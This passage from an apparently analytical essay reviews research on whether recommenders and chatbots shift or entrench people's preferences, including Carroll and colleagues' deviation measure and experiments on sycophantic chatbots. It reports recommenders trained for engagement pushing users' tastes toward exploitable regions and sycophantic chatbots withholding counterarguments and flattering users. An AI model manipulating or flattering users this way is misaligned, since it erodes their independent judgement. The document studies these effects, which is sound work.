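The remaining ingredient is the deviation measure, which Carroll and colleagues write as D. It works as it did for initial preferences, but with the user's natural preferences as the reference point:

D = expected sum over picks of (value under actual preferences − value under natural preferences)

For example, suppose a listener's taste is a pair of numbers, the first for folk and the second for jazz, and each song is described the same way. A song's value to a listener is the product of the two folk numbers plus the product of the two jazz numbers. A listener starts with a taste of (1, 0), pure folk. With a random feed, his taste would have moved to (0.6, 0.8), but the recommender has kept it at (1, 0).

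Suppose he picks a pure folk song, (1, 0). To him it is worth 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. To the listener he would have become, it is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The song adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to D, so the entrenchment registers. If the formula used his initial taste as the reference instead, the song would add 1 − 1 = 0.

Now suppose he picks a song that mixes the two styles, (0.8, 0.6). It is worth 0.8 to him and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 to the listener he would have become, so it adds 0.8 − 0.96 = −0.16 to D. This counts in the recommender's favor, even though his taste is as stuck as before. If he plays two folk songs and five mixed ones, D is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and a designer who looks only at D would conclude that the recommender had no effect on him.

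D can be negative, unlike an ordinary distance, because it measures whether the things a person picks would also have suited the person they would have become. Entrenchment affects D only through those picks. A recommender that narrows what a listener hears to folk will usually produce a positive D, because his picks are then one-sided as well. A recommender that shows him a broad range but keeps his taste from developing in some other way may produce a D near zero. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could easily substitute another formula. Measuring the gap between the two tastes, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), would give the same answer whatever he played, but it would rely even more on the network's estimates of tastes that nobody can observe.

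The formula also determines what a recommender learns when D is part of its reward. After rescaling, subtracting D from engagement amounts to adding each pick's natural value to its present value. The table gives the recommender's reward for each song under three versions of the objective, in a simplified case where it can hold the listener's taste anywhere between the two points and then plays songs that match his taste exactly.

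| Where the recommender holds his taste | Present + natural value | Present + initial value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, (1, 0) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Halfway, (0.89, 0.45) | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.79 |
| At his natural taste, (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The recommender does best by letting him change if it is trained with the natural term alone, by keeping him where he was if it is trained with the initial term alone, and by stopping him halfway if it is trained with both. Carroll and colleagues used all three values, and they don't report training a recommender with the natural term alone. They present the combination as a way to hedge between several reasonable ideas of what is good for a user, but in this example hedging partly entrenches him.

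### The simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because checking the estimates requires knowing people's true preferences. Each user's taste and each item are directions on a circle, and users value an item more the smaller the angle between the two. Users' tastes start at around 130 degrees, then change according to rules adapted from an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy, given what the feed has been showing them. Users whose tastes are near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them, especially near 270.

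With a random feed, users drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-run engagement drove them to the other region instead and concentrated them there. A recommender trained only on the next choice had the same effect, but weaker. The table shows the scores for both and for a third recommender, trained by reinforcement learning on the combined objective. Each score is the total value of the items a user picked, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

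| Value of the picks under | Next choice only | Long-run engagement | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Subtracting the last row from the first gives D for natural change. It is 8.58 for the engagement-trained recommender, 3.70 for the one trained on the next choice and 0.71 for the one trained on the combined objective. Users of the first recommender were choosing things that they would, on balance, have disliked if their preferences had changed naturally. The combined objective removed most of that gap but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

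This is good evidence that the method can detect and restrain a recommender that pushes people toward new preferences. We can learn little from it about entrenchment, because no recommender in the experiment benefited from keeping users at 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the setting so that a system trained for engagement would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The static baseline also detects that kind of influence, as the second row shows, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two baselines. We also can't attribute the improvement specifically to the natural term, because the combined objective rewarded closeness to initial preferences too.

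The simulation's geometry suggests how a test of entrenchment would work. Suppose a user's natural taste has reached 80 degrees, but a recommender keeps the actual user at the starting point of 130 and shows items to match. Each pick would be worth 1 to the actual user and the cosine of 50 degrees, about 0.64, to the natural one, which would add 0.36 to D. A static baseline would register 0. If the recommender had instead driven the user to 270 degrees, each pick would add 1.98 to D. The baseline of natural change would therefore register entrenchment, but at less than a fifth of the strength, because 130 degrees is only 50 degrees from the natural taste, while 270 is almost opposite it.

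Estimation errors can more easily hide a weaker signal. The scores in the table use the true rules by which the simulated users changed, which no platform would know. Carroll and colleagues also calculated the scores with their networks. They had trained these on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each and tested them on another 2,500. For the engagement-trained recommender, the networks' estimate of the value of the picks under natural preferences was 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. Subtracting 2.05 from their estimate of present engagement, 5.58, gives a D of 3.53. The true D was 8.58, so the estimated D was too low by more than half. The estimated scores still ranked the recommenders in the right order, and a recommender trained entirely on choices simulated by the networks did nearly as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves.

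The networks had many examples of something close to natural change to learn from, because in half of the histories the old recommender had shown the same unfiltered mix as the random feed 80 per cent of the time. Even so, Carroll and colleagues found that the networks were somewhat less accurate at reconstructing how a user would have developed with a random feed than at their other tasks. They add that they can't guarantee the results would carry over to real users, whose preferences also depend on beliefs about the world and probably change in more complicated ways.

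The estimate of D had a smaller error for the recommender trained on the combined objective, at 1.54 against a true value of 0.71. Its users had stayed closer to both their initial and their natural preferences. Users whom a recommender keeps from changing would also stay close to their initial preferences, so the error for them might be small too. But it would have to be small compared with a gap of 0.36 per pick, and the experiment didn't include a recommender of this kind to test that.

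## Do recommender systems and feeds narrow what people see and like?

A recommender can limit what someone sees or change what they like, and either can happen without the other. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) use "filter bubble" for a system showing a user a limited range of content, and "echo chamber" for a user's interest growing or shrinking because they keep seeing the same thing.

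### How an interest can run to extremes

In their model, a user's interest in an item is a number, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. An item can also be a whole category, such as folk music. The system shows her something, she clicks or ignores it, and her response changes both the system's predictions and her interest. To study the second change alone, Jiang and colleagues first take away the system's choice and ask what happens if it shows her the same item again and again. The simplest version of the rule is

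next interest = (1 + k) × present interest + b

where k sets how strongly the interest feeds on itself and b is a constant drift. Suppose b is zero. If k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to about 2.6 after ten showings, and an interest of −1 falls to about −2.6. If k is −0.1, the two shrink to about 0.35 and −0.35. The same exposure can therefore drive likes and dislikes apart or wear them out. In general the interest settles down if k is between −2 and 0, and grows exponentially if k is above 0.

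Real responses depend partly on chance, so Jiang and colleagues also let each step vary at random. They prove that an interest will eventually pass any limit, however distant, if there is a threshold above which it always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. It may still come back. It goes to an extreme for good if two more conditions hold. No single step can exceed a fixed size, and the interest must on average rise by more than some fixed amount when the liking is strong enough and fall by more than some fixed amount when the dislike is strong enough. They call these conditions mild, but whether real tastes meet them is an open question, since nobody observes interest directly. A listener who gets bored with folk, for example, has a negative k, so a strong liking for it would tend to fall.

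In this model, a recommender affects how fast the process runs by choosing what to show and how often. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who was shown five of 100 items per round for 5,000 rounds. Each response moved her interest in an item by up to 0.01. They compared five recommenders. One picked items at random, one started with her exact interests and showed the top five, and one started with information about which items would change her interests fastest. The other two were standard learning algorithms that had to learn her interests by trial and error. Under every recommender except the random one, the items she saw and her strongest interests quickly narrowed to five. This happened faster with the two recommenders that started with information about her than with the two that had to learn it. Her interests also moved away from their starting point under the random recommender,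 but much more slowly.

In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, adding a little random noise to the recommender that had access to her interests sped up the process, because the noise turned up items whose appeal grew faster than that of her original favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed it again. The best remedy was to keep exploring at random while adding new items at a steady rate, so that the system never had to show any one item repeatedly.

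Jiang and colleagues measure this as the distance between a user's present interests and her initial ones, a static baseline. That suits their subject, interests that become extreme, but it would not detect a feed that stopped her interests from developing. Their model also raises a problem for the natural-change baseline of Carroll and colleagues, who use a random feed to represent the absence of influence. If interests behave as the model assumes, a random feed also pushes them towards extremes, so comparing another feed with it would leave out that part of the effect.

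### Ranges that shrink without a recommender

Nguyen (2014) describes an early test using data from real users of MovieLens, a site where people rate films and get recommendations. The researchers divided each person's history into blocks of ten ratings and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. They left out each person's first 15 ratings and the three months after them, partly because new users often rate films they saw before joining. As people went on using the site, the films it recommended to them became more alike, and so did the films they rated. In the published paper, Nguyen, Hui and their co-authors call the narrowing of the recommendations slight.

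The range of films people rated shrank over time, but it shrank more among users who never took recommendations than among those who took them in at least half of their blocks. A static baseline would therefore penalize the recommender for narrowing that also occurred without its help. Against a natural-change baseline based on the users who never took recommendations, the recommender would appear to have kept people's range wider.

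This evidence is weaker than an experiment because people sorted themselves into the groups. Someone curious about unfamiliar films may be more willing to try a recommendation and less likely to settle into one genre. Still, the comparison shows that a shrinking range is not enough to prove that a recommender caused the narrowing.

In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar suggest why the range of what people choose might shrink on its own. People can't know how much they will enjoy a film until they have watched it, but they learn something about similar films from each one they watch. In the paper's example, a person choosing among four films at first expects a value of 0 from each. She watches one and enjoys it, at a value of 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from each of the two films most like it and 0.125 from the one least like it, so she picks a similar film next.

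If she dislikes the first film (−0.5), she then expects −0.25 from the similar films and −0.125 from the different one. She expects the different film to be better, but she is also less sure what it would be like. If she is cautious enough to accept a slightly worse film in return for fewer surprises, she still chooses a similar one. Her range can therefore shrink after a bad experience as well as a good one.

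A recommendation can interrupt this by telling her that a film far from her usual choices is good. In simulations by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations led each person to explore more widely but also made people more similar to one another, because the system gave everyone the same information about quality. Aridor and colleagues propose judging a recommendation by whether it leads someone to a better choice than they would have made without it. Someone who has just enjoyed *John Wick* would probably have found the sequel unaided, so recommending it is accurate but adds little. This is the same comparison that underlies a natural-change baseline, applied to a single choice.

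A different set of assumptions gives the opposite result. In *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022) model a recommender that only offers items from groups already in the user's recent history. Suppose that history holds three songs, in the order jazz, folk, folk. If the listener accepts a folk recommendation, the jazz song drops out because it is the oldest, and the system then offers only folk. Xu and colleagues prove that a user who follows every recommendation will eventually be left with one group permanently, however many groups there are. A user who ignores every recommendation avoids this, because the model gives that user a fixed chance of picking from each group every time.

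Those assumptions leave out the most important parts of Aridor and colleagues' work, where the recommender can point people to something outside their history and users form habits even without it. The MovieLens result fits their account better, at least for films on that site. If the listener started with three folk songs, a static baseline would also miss the trap that Xu and colleagues describe.

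### Does personalization narrow what people choose?

People who follow recommendations may differ from those who don't, and random assignment removes this problem. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, each user had a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based mainly on the user's music listening. The other group was shown the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

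Holtz and colleagues measured how varied each person's podcast listening was with Shannon entropy:

diversity = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

where each s is the share of listening in one of Spotify's 13 podcast categories. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0. Someone who divides their time equally between comedy and news scores about 0.69, and an equal split among four categories gives about 1.39.

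Personalization raised the number of podcasts streamed per person by 28.9 per cent. Among people who streamed at least one, diversity was 11.5 per cent lower in the personalized group. Holtz and colleagues warn that the 11.5 per cent figure is not a causal effect, because the personalized shelf attracted people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, so the two groups of listeners differed. They used a statistical model to estimate the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf, and found a drop of 0.07 on the entropy scale. Part of this drop may be due to how Spotify labels podcasts. A show with two category labels counts as varied listening by itself, and the personalized shelf may have led people to shows with fewer labels.

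A static baseline, which compares people with their own earlier behavior, can't detect narrowing in this experiment. Nobody in it had streamed a podcast on Spotify before, so anyone who started listening had a wider range than at the start, whichever shelf they saw. Comparing the groups does reveal narrowing, but only relative to a list of popular podcasts, which is itself a recommendation. The experiment can't show what these people would have listened to if Spotify had suggested nothing.

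The experiment also provides weak evidence about tastes, as well as choices. In parts of the app it had not altered, such as search, diversity was 3.3 per cent lower in the personalized group among people who streamed from there. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect what people look for unprompted. But Spotify removed the shelf as soon as someone streamed or followed a podcast, so some of these people may have been returning to a show they had first found on it.

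Personalization also made listeners differ more from one another, by about 6 per cent on a separate measure. Holtz and colleagues contrast this with an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar. In that experiment, recommendations left each person's range the same or slightly wider and made people more alike, as in the simulations by Aridor and colleagues. Holtz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the algorithm, the setting and the definition of diversity. Whether recommenders narrow people's choices therefore depends on the recommender and what it replaces.

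Political content shows the same dependence. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. In the balanced version, two agreed with the video they had just seen and two disagreed. In the slanted version, three agreed and one disagreed. Across three studies of about 2,500 people each, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often in the slanted version than in the balanced one, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Random choices would have shifted by about 12 points, so the mix of recommendations could explain most of the narrowing. In both versions, participants also chose videos from their own side 4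 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

On X (formerly Twitter), the feed algorithm gave Democrats a wider mix of political views but reduced the share of posts from news organizations across all users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that users would get from the platform's algorithmic feed and from its chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political content in the algorithmic feed and 5.4 per cent in the chronological one. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 54.2 and 52.4 per cent. Across all users, posts from news organizations were less than half as common in the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists and entertainment accounts were more common. Measuring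 only the balance of left and right would miss that loss of news.

### Do slanted feeds hold opinions in place?

Liu and colleagues surveyed participants about a week before they used the video site and again right after. They used the answers to score each person's position on the issue from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted recommendations had almost no measurable effect on these scores. The two exceptions were in the third study, on the minimum wage. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 more conservative than those who got balanced ones, and moderates who began with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. A fourth study showed some people a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos. Liu and colleagues report no detectable polarizing effect across the four studies.

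Comparing the two versions would in principle capture entrenchment, but people watched for only 23 minutes on average. The slanted videos could prevent a change of mind only if the balanced ones would have caused one in that time. The woman with doubts about rent control would drift by 2 points out of 100 in her first week, or 0.02 on this scale. The smallest effects the three studies could reliably detect were between 0.02 and 0.04, so her drift over 23 minutes would be far too small to detect.

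The null result is therefore good evidence against rapid persuasion by slanted recommendations, but weak evidence about entrenchment. Liu and colleagues note that 23 minutes of exposure is far longer than the median of 101 seconds in the persuasion studies they reviewed, and that the choice of first video did affect moderates. So their method could detect persuasion when it occurred. They don't claim to rule out effects of months or years of viewing. In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also acknowledge practical limits on how small an effect an academic experiment can detect.

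Gauthier and colleagues ran a much longer experiment with 4,965 active X users in the United States in summer 2023. Users could then choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. For three of the measured outcomes, the table shows the percentage of each group with that outcome at the end.

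| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off had an effect of 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt about each party. Gauthier and colleagues report that the shift came mostly from Republicans and independents.

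The researchers asked about Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities only at the end, so these views can't be compared with a static baseline. Comparing the randomly assigned groups still shows that the algorithm made a difference, but not whether that difference was entrenchment. The share of people who called the investigations unacceptable was 5.6 percentage points higher with the algorithmic feed. These additional people may have newly adopted that view, or they may have already held it and would have dropped it on the chronological feed. Either would produce the same gap at the end. Asking the same question at the start would have helped to distinguish these explanations, by showing whether the view became more common in one group or less common in the other.

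Switching the algorithm off tests more directly whether a feed holds opinions in place. If it does, people who leave the feed should start to change their opinions. They didn't, even though this comparison had a larger sample, with 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed against 1,206 people in the other comparison. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which Gauthier and colleagues discuss, had a similar result. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but did not detectably change their attitudes.

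One explanation is that these feeds hadn't been keeping anyone's opinions from changing. Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm's influence continues after people turn it off. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who later turn the algorithm off still see posts from the accounts it led them to, so they have little reason to return to their earlier views.

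The two halves of the experiment resemble the two inaction baselines. Turning the algorithm off leaves in place everything it has already done, as the stepwise baseline does, so that baseline would show almost no effect here. The group that switched the algorithm on comes closer to the other baseline, inaction from the start, which compares people with someone who never had the algorithm. The match is imperfect because some members of that group may have used the algorithmic feed before. A platform that wanted to show its feed was harmless could truthfully report the result of turning the algorithm off and never test the effect of turning it on.

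The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. No participant switched the algorithm on and later off, so the results don't show anyone changing and then failing to change back. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older, more educated and more interested in news than the rest. The contrast between switching on and off remained after adjusting for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might contribute to it.

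Old recommendations don't always persist in this way. In an experiment described by Liu and colleagues, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated YouTube accounts the viewing histories of real users with extreme tastes, then switched the accounts to moderate videos. The recommendations soon became moderate too. This shows that a system may stop narrowing what someone sees once their behaviour changes, though not whether a real person would make that switch. On X, by contrast, the list of followed accounts preserves a person's earlier choices.

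Seven weeks would be long enough to detect entrenchment of opinions as changeable as the woman's view on rent control, which would fall by about 10 points in that time, but it may be too short for deeper commitments. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift. We therefore can't tell from the lack of an effect on party identification whether the feed helps keep people loyal to a party over the years.

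### Taking people away from their usual sources

If people's usual sources keep their views from changing, removing those sources should let their views change. Switching off one algorithm removes them only partly, because people keep using the platform and following the same accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments that went further and had people deactivate Facebook. Deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarization. During the 2020 election, it reduced reported net votes for Trump, though this effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

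These experiments come close to comparing a person's views with what they would be if the system did nothing. In the 2018 experiment, people who kept their accounts might have looked unchanged against a static baseline, but they were more polarized than they would have been without Facebook. The result doesn't isolate the recommender's effect, because deactivating an account also removes friends' posts, groups and news, and frees up time.

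A television experiment changed people's sources more sharply, though it involved no recommender. In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and paid a randomly chosen group to watch its rival CNN instead for about a month. Most were committed conservatives who had chosen Fox themselves. By the end of the month, those who switched differed from the other Fox viewers in some factual beliefs, including beliefs about Covid-19, and in some political attitudes. These differences had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed the viewers again some time after the payments stopped.

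A comparison with a static baseline would have shown no effect on a loyal Fox viewer whose opinions were the same in October as in August. The comparison with the CNN group shows that such a viewer's opinions would have been different after a month of other news. This is some evidence that the usual viewing had kept those opinions from changing. The later fading of the effect fits this explanation, since people who go back to their old source should drift back to their old views.

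However, the results would look much the same if Fox had not been holding viewers' opinions in place and CNN had simply persuaded people for as long as they watched it. Persuasion often wears off once the messages stop. CNN has its own slant, so a month of watching it doesn't show how views would change naturally, any more than hearing the one-sided assistant's arguments against rent control does. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a third group paid to watch neither channel. If that group's views also moved away from those of regular Fox viewers, CNN's persuasion could not be the reason.

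## Do agreeable chatbots keep people from changing their minds?

Many chatbot experiments have the same gap as the Fox News experiment, because they compare one chatbot with another and include nobody who used neither. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also includes decisions people made without a chatbot.

Their 1,510 participants in the United States each made ten decisions from a set of 30, most of them for real money. They decided, for example, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and shares, and how strongly to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. After reading about a decision, participants said which of two options they leaned towards. In the $3 decision, one option was to give the stranger a substantial amount and the other was to give little or nothing.

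For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to choose straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. The conversations lasted about three minutes and began with a message stating the participant's leaning. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

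### The moderation a sycophantic chatbot withheld

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann used a language model to identify these arguments in the transcripts, and its results matched those of human raters 79 per cent of the time on a sample.

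If agreement pushes people further the way they already lean, agreeable chatbots should widen the gap between people who lean opposite ways. Without a chatbot, the gap between their choices averaged 1.03 standard deviations. The table shows how each chatbot changed people's choices compared with no conversation.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People leaning towards the higher option | −0.113 | −0.012 |
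| People leaning towards the lower option | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Gap between the two groups | −0.216 | −0.033 |

The ordinary chatbot moved both groups away from their initial leanings and narrowed the gap between them by about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged, and its effect of −0.033 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two chatbots, 0.18 standard deviations, is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

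Whether the more sycophantic chatbot had an effect therefore depends on what people would have done instead. Those who would have decided alone lost nothing, but those who would have asked an ordinary assistant missed most of the moderation in their views that it would have produced.

Which of these two chatbots an impact penalty penalizes depends on the inaction policy its designers choose. If they choose "no conversation", the penalty counts the ordinary chatbot's shift of about 0.11 in each group and almost nothing for the more sycophantic one. Although this baseline is meant to follow natural change, it would rank the agreeable chatbot higher, just as a static baseline does with the rent-control assistants. If the designers instead choose an ordinary assistant as the inaction policy, the penalty applies to the more sycophantic chatbot.

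The natural-change baseline worked better in the rent-control example because the woman's doubts were already growing on their own. But few people's views would shift unprompted during a three-minute conversation, so the chatbot had little natural change to prevent. The experiment can instead detect a chatbot's failure to prompt a change that another chatbot would have prompted. The figures are also group averages, and individuals may have moved further in opposite directions that cancelled out.

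### Why the ordinary chatbot moderated people

In one of the decisions, three players with $3 each secretly choose how much to put into a shared fund, which the researchers multiply by 1.2 and divide equally. One participant who was leaning towards giving little worked through the sums with the ordinary chatbot. It suggested giving 40 to 50 per cent, and the participant gave $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning told the more sycophantic chatbot that people had been ungenerous in the past. That chatbot encouraged the participant to trust their instincts, and the participant gave nothing.

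Two conversations can't show that the chatbots caused the different choices, but the wider results fit the same explanation. On decisions with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who talked to no chatbot. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's level of agreement or flattery did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the ordinary chatbot pointed out enough overlooked information to outweigh its bias.

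The more sycophantic chatbot seems to have withheld mainly counterarguments. Across decisions and chatbots, each percentage-point increase in the share of supporting arguments was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less moderation. If that relationship held for a chatbot that argued equally for both sides, that chatbot would narrow the gap by 0.13 standard deviations more than the ordinary chatbot did. This is an extrapolation, because Conlon and Schwardmann did not test such a chatbot.

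Three of the decisions offered only two options, which makes the figure of 0.18 less reliable. With two options, any random switching moves people away from their initial leaning and so looks like moderation. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with how sure people were of the higher option, the gap changed by −0.141 for the ordinary chatbot and −0.008 for the more sycophantic one. The difference between the chatbots fell to 0.13 but remained clear.

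The result also depends on the underlying model, because the same sycophancy instruction reduced moderation much more with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o. With GPT-5.2, the ordinary version narrowed the gap by 0.261 and the more sycophantic version widened it by 0.054, a difference of about 0.32. With GPT-4o, the ordinary version narrowed the gap by 0.171 and the more sycophantic version narrowed it by 0.118, a difference of about 0.05.

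### What experts expected, and how typical the chatbots were

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the result. Of these, 85 per cent correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. But assuming that it was, 82.3 per cent predicted that it would push people further apart. Only six researchers predicted both that it would bring people together and that sycophancy would work against this. Noticing that a chatbot's replies are sycophantic is evidently a poor way to predict how they affect people's choices.

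The researchers also sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic one. The results for the more sycophantic chatbot therefore show what could happen if companies made their products more agreeable. Models released since 2024 showed no clear trend toward greater sycophancy.

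The 30 decisions were new to most participants, who had formed their leanings only moments earlier. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have a stronger effect where people's identity or self-image is involved.

### Quarrels and politics

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people's quarrels with one another. In their first experiment, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. Each then read a chatbot's reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people each had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to endorse them less often.

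Afterwards, participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic chatbot.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

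If the man who quarrelled with his brother over an inheritance resembles these participants, a less agreeable chatbot would leave him less sure that he is right and more willing to make up. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. This is a form of narrowing, and they suggest it may explain why people became less willing to repair the relationship.

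Neither experiment included people who used no chatbot. The agreeable chatbot may have made participants surer of themselves, or it may have had no effect while the other chatbot changed their minds. In the second case, it would look harmless compared with no chatbot, as the more sycophantic chatbot did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Participants also described their conflicts from their own side, so there is no way to know how many of them owed an apology.

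The two studies reach different conclusions but are compatible. The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' quarrel experiments was about as agreeable as commercial models, so it was closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot than to their more sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues compared that level of agreement with a lower one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a higher one and with no conversation. In both studies, the more agreeable of two chatbots left people closer to where they had started or surer of their position. Only Conlon and Schwardmann could check whether talking to an ordinary chatbot was worse than having no conversation, and it was not for the decisions they studied.

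Rathje and colleagues studied conversations about four highly polarized political issues. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, report that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot in that study made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterward. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models in the same study had no effect on attitudes, and the shifts sometimes appeared when the researchers had made a model explicitly sycophantic or the opposite. The study therefore doesn't establish that the chatbots most people use harden political views.

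### Chatbots that always agree or always object

A chatbot can also agree or disagree regardless of what the user says. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. One chatbot supported everything the participant argued, one opposed it, and one gave an argument for each side. All three ran on GPT-3.5, an old model. The researchers counted any difference between a participant's answers before and after the discussion as a change of stance, including a move to "not sure".

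Sixteen of the 27 people with the opposing chatbot changed their stance (59 per cent), compared with nine of 27 with the reinforcing one (33 per cent) and nine of 29 with the balanced one (31 per cent). The difference between opposing and balanced is statistically significant. The paper reports the difference between opposing and reinforcing as non-significant in its text but significant in its summary table. The p-value calculated from the counts is about 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

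A third of the people who used the reinforcing chatbot, which agreed with everything they said, still changed their answer. Some of them may have been unsure from the start, or may have changed their minds while putting their reasons into words. Every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the reinforcing one prevented any changes. The balanced chatbot changed no more minds than the reinforcing one, which doesn't support the idea that hearing both sides is enough to make people reconsider. But with fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

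Participants then discussed the same question with a member of the research team, who disagreed with them at first and then worked towards a consensus. Those who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49 per cent of their replies, compared with 31 per cent for those who had used the opposing one. If the reinforcing chatbot had made people more stubborn, they should have agreed less. But they may have picked up the habit of agreeing from the chatbot, which began its replies that way, and an agreeable phrase doesn't show that someone has changed their mind.

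### Confidence that rises while the answer stays the same

Someone can give the same answer before and after a conversation but be much surer of it afterwards. Batista and Griffiths tested this with a guessing game that psychologists have used since 1960. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

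The chatbots differed in how they chose these sequences. For someone who guessed "up by two", one chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits the guess, and another might offer 2-8-14, which doesn't. A third took its sequences from a random list. The fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, given instructions to run the game but none on how to choose sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
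|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

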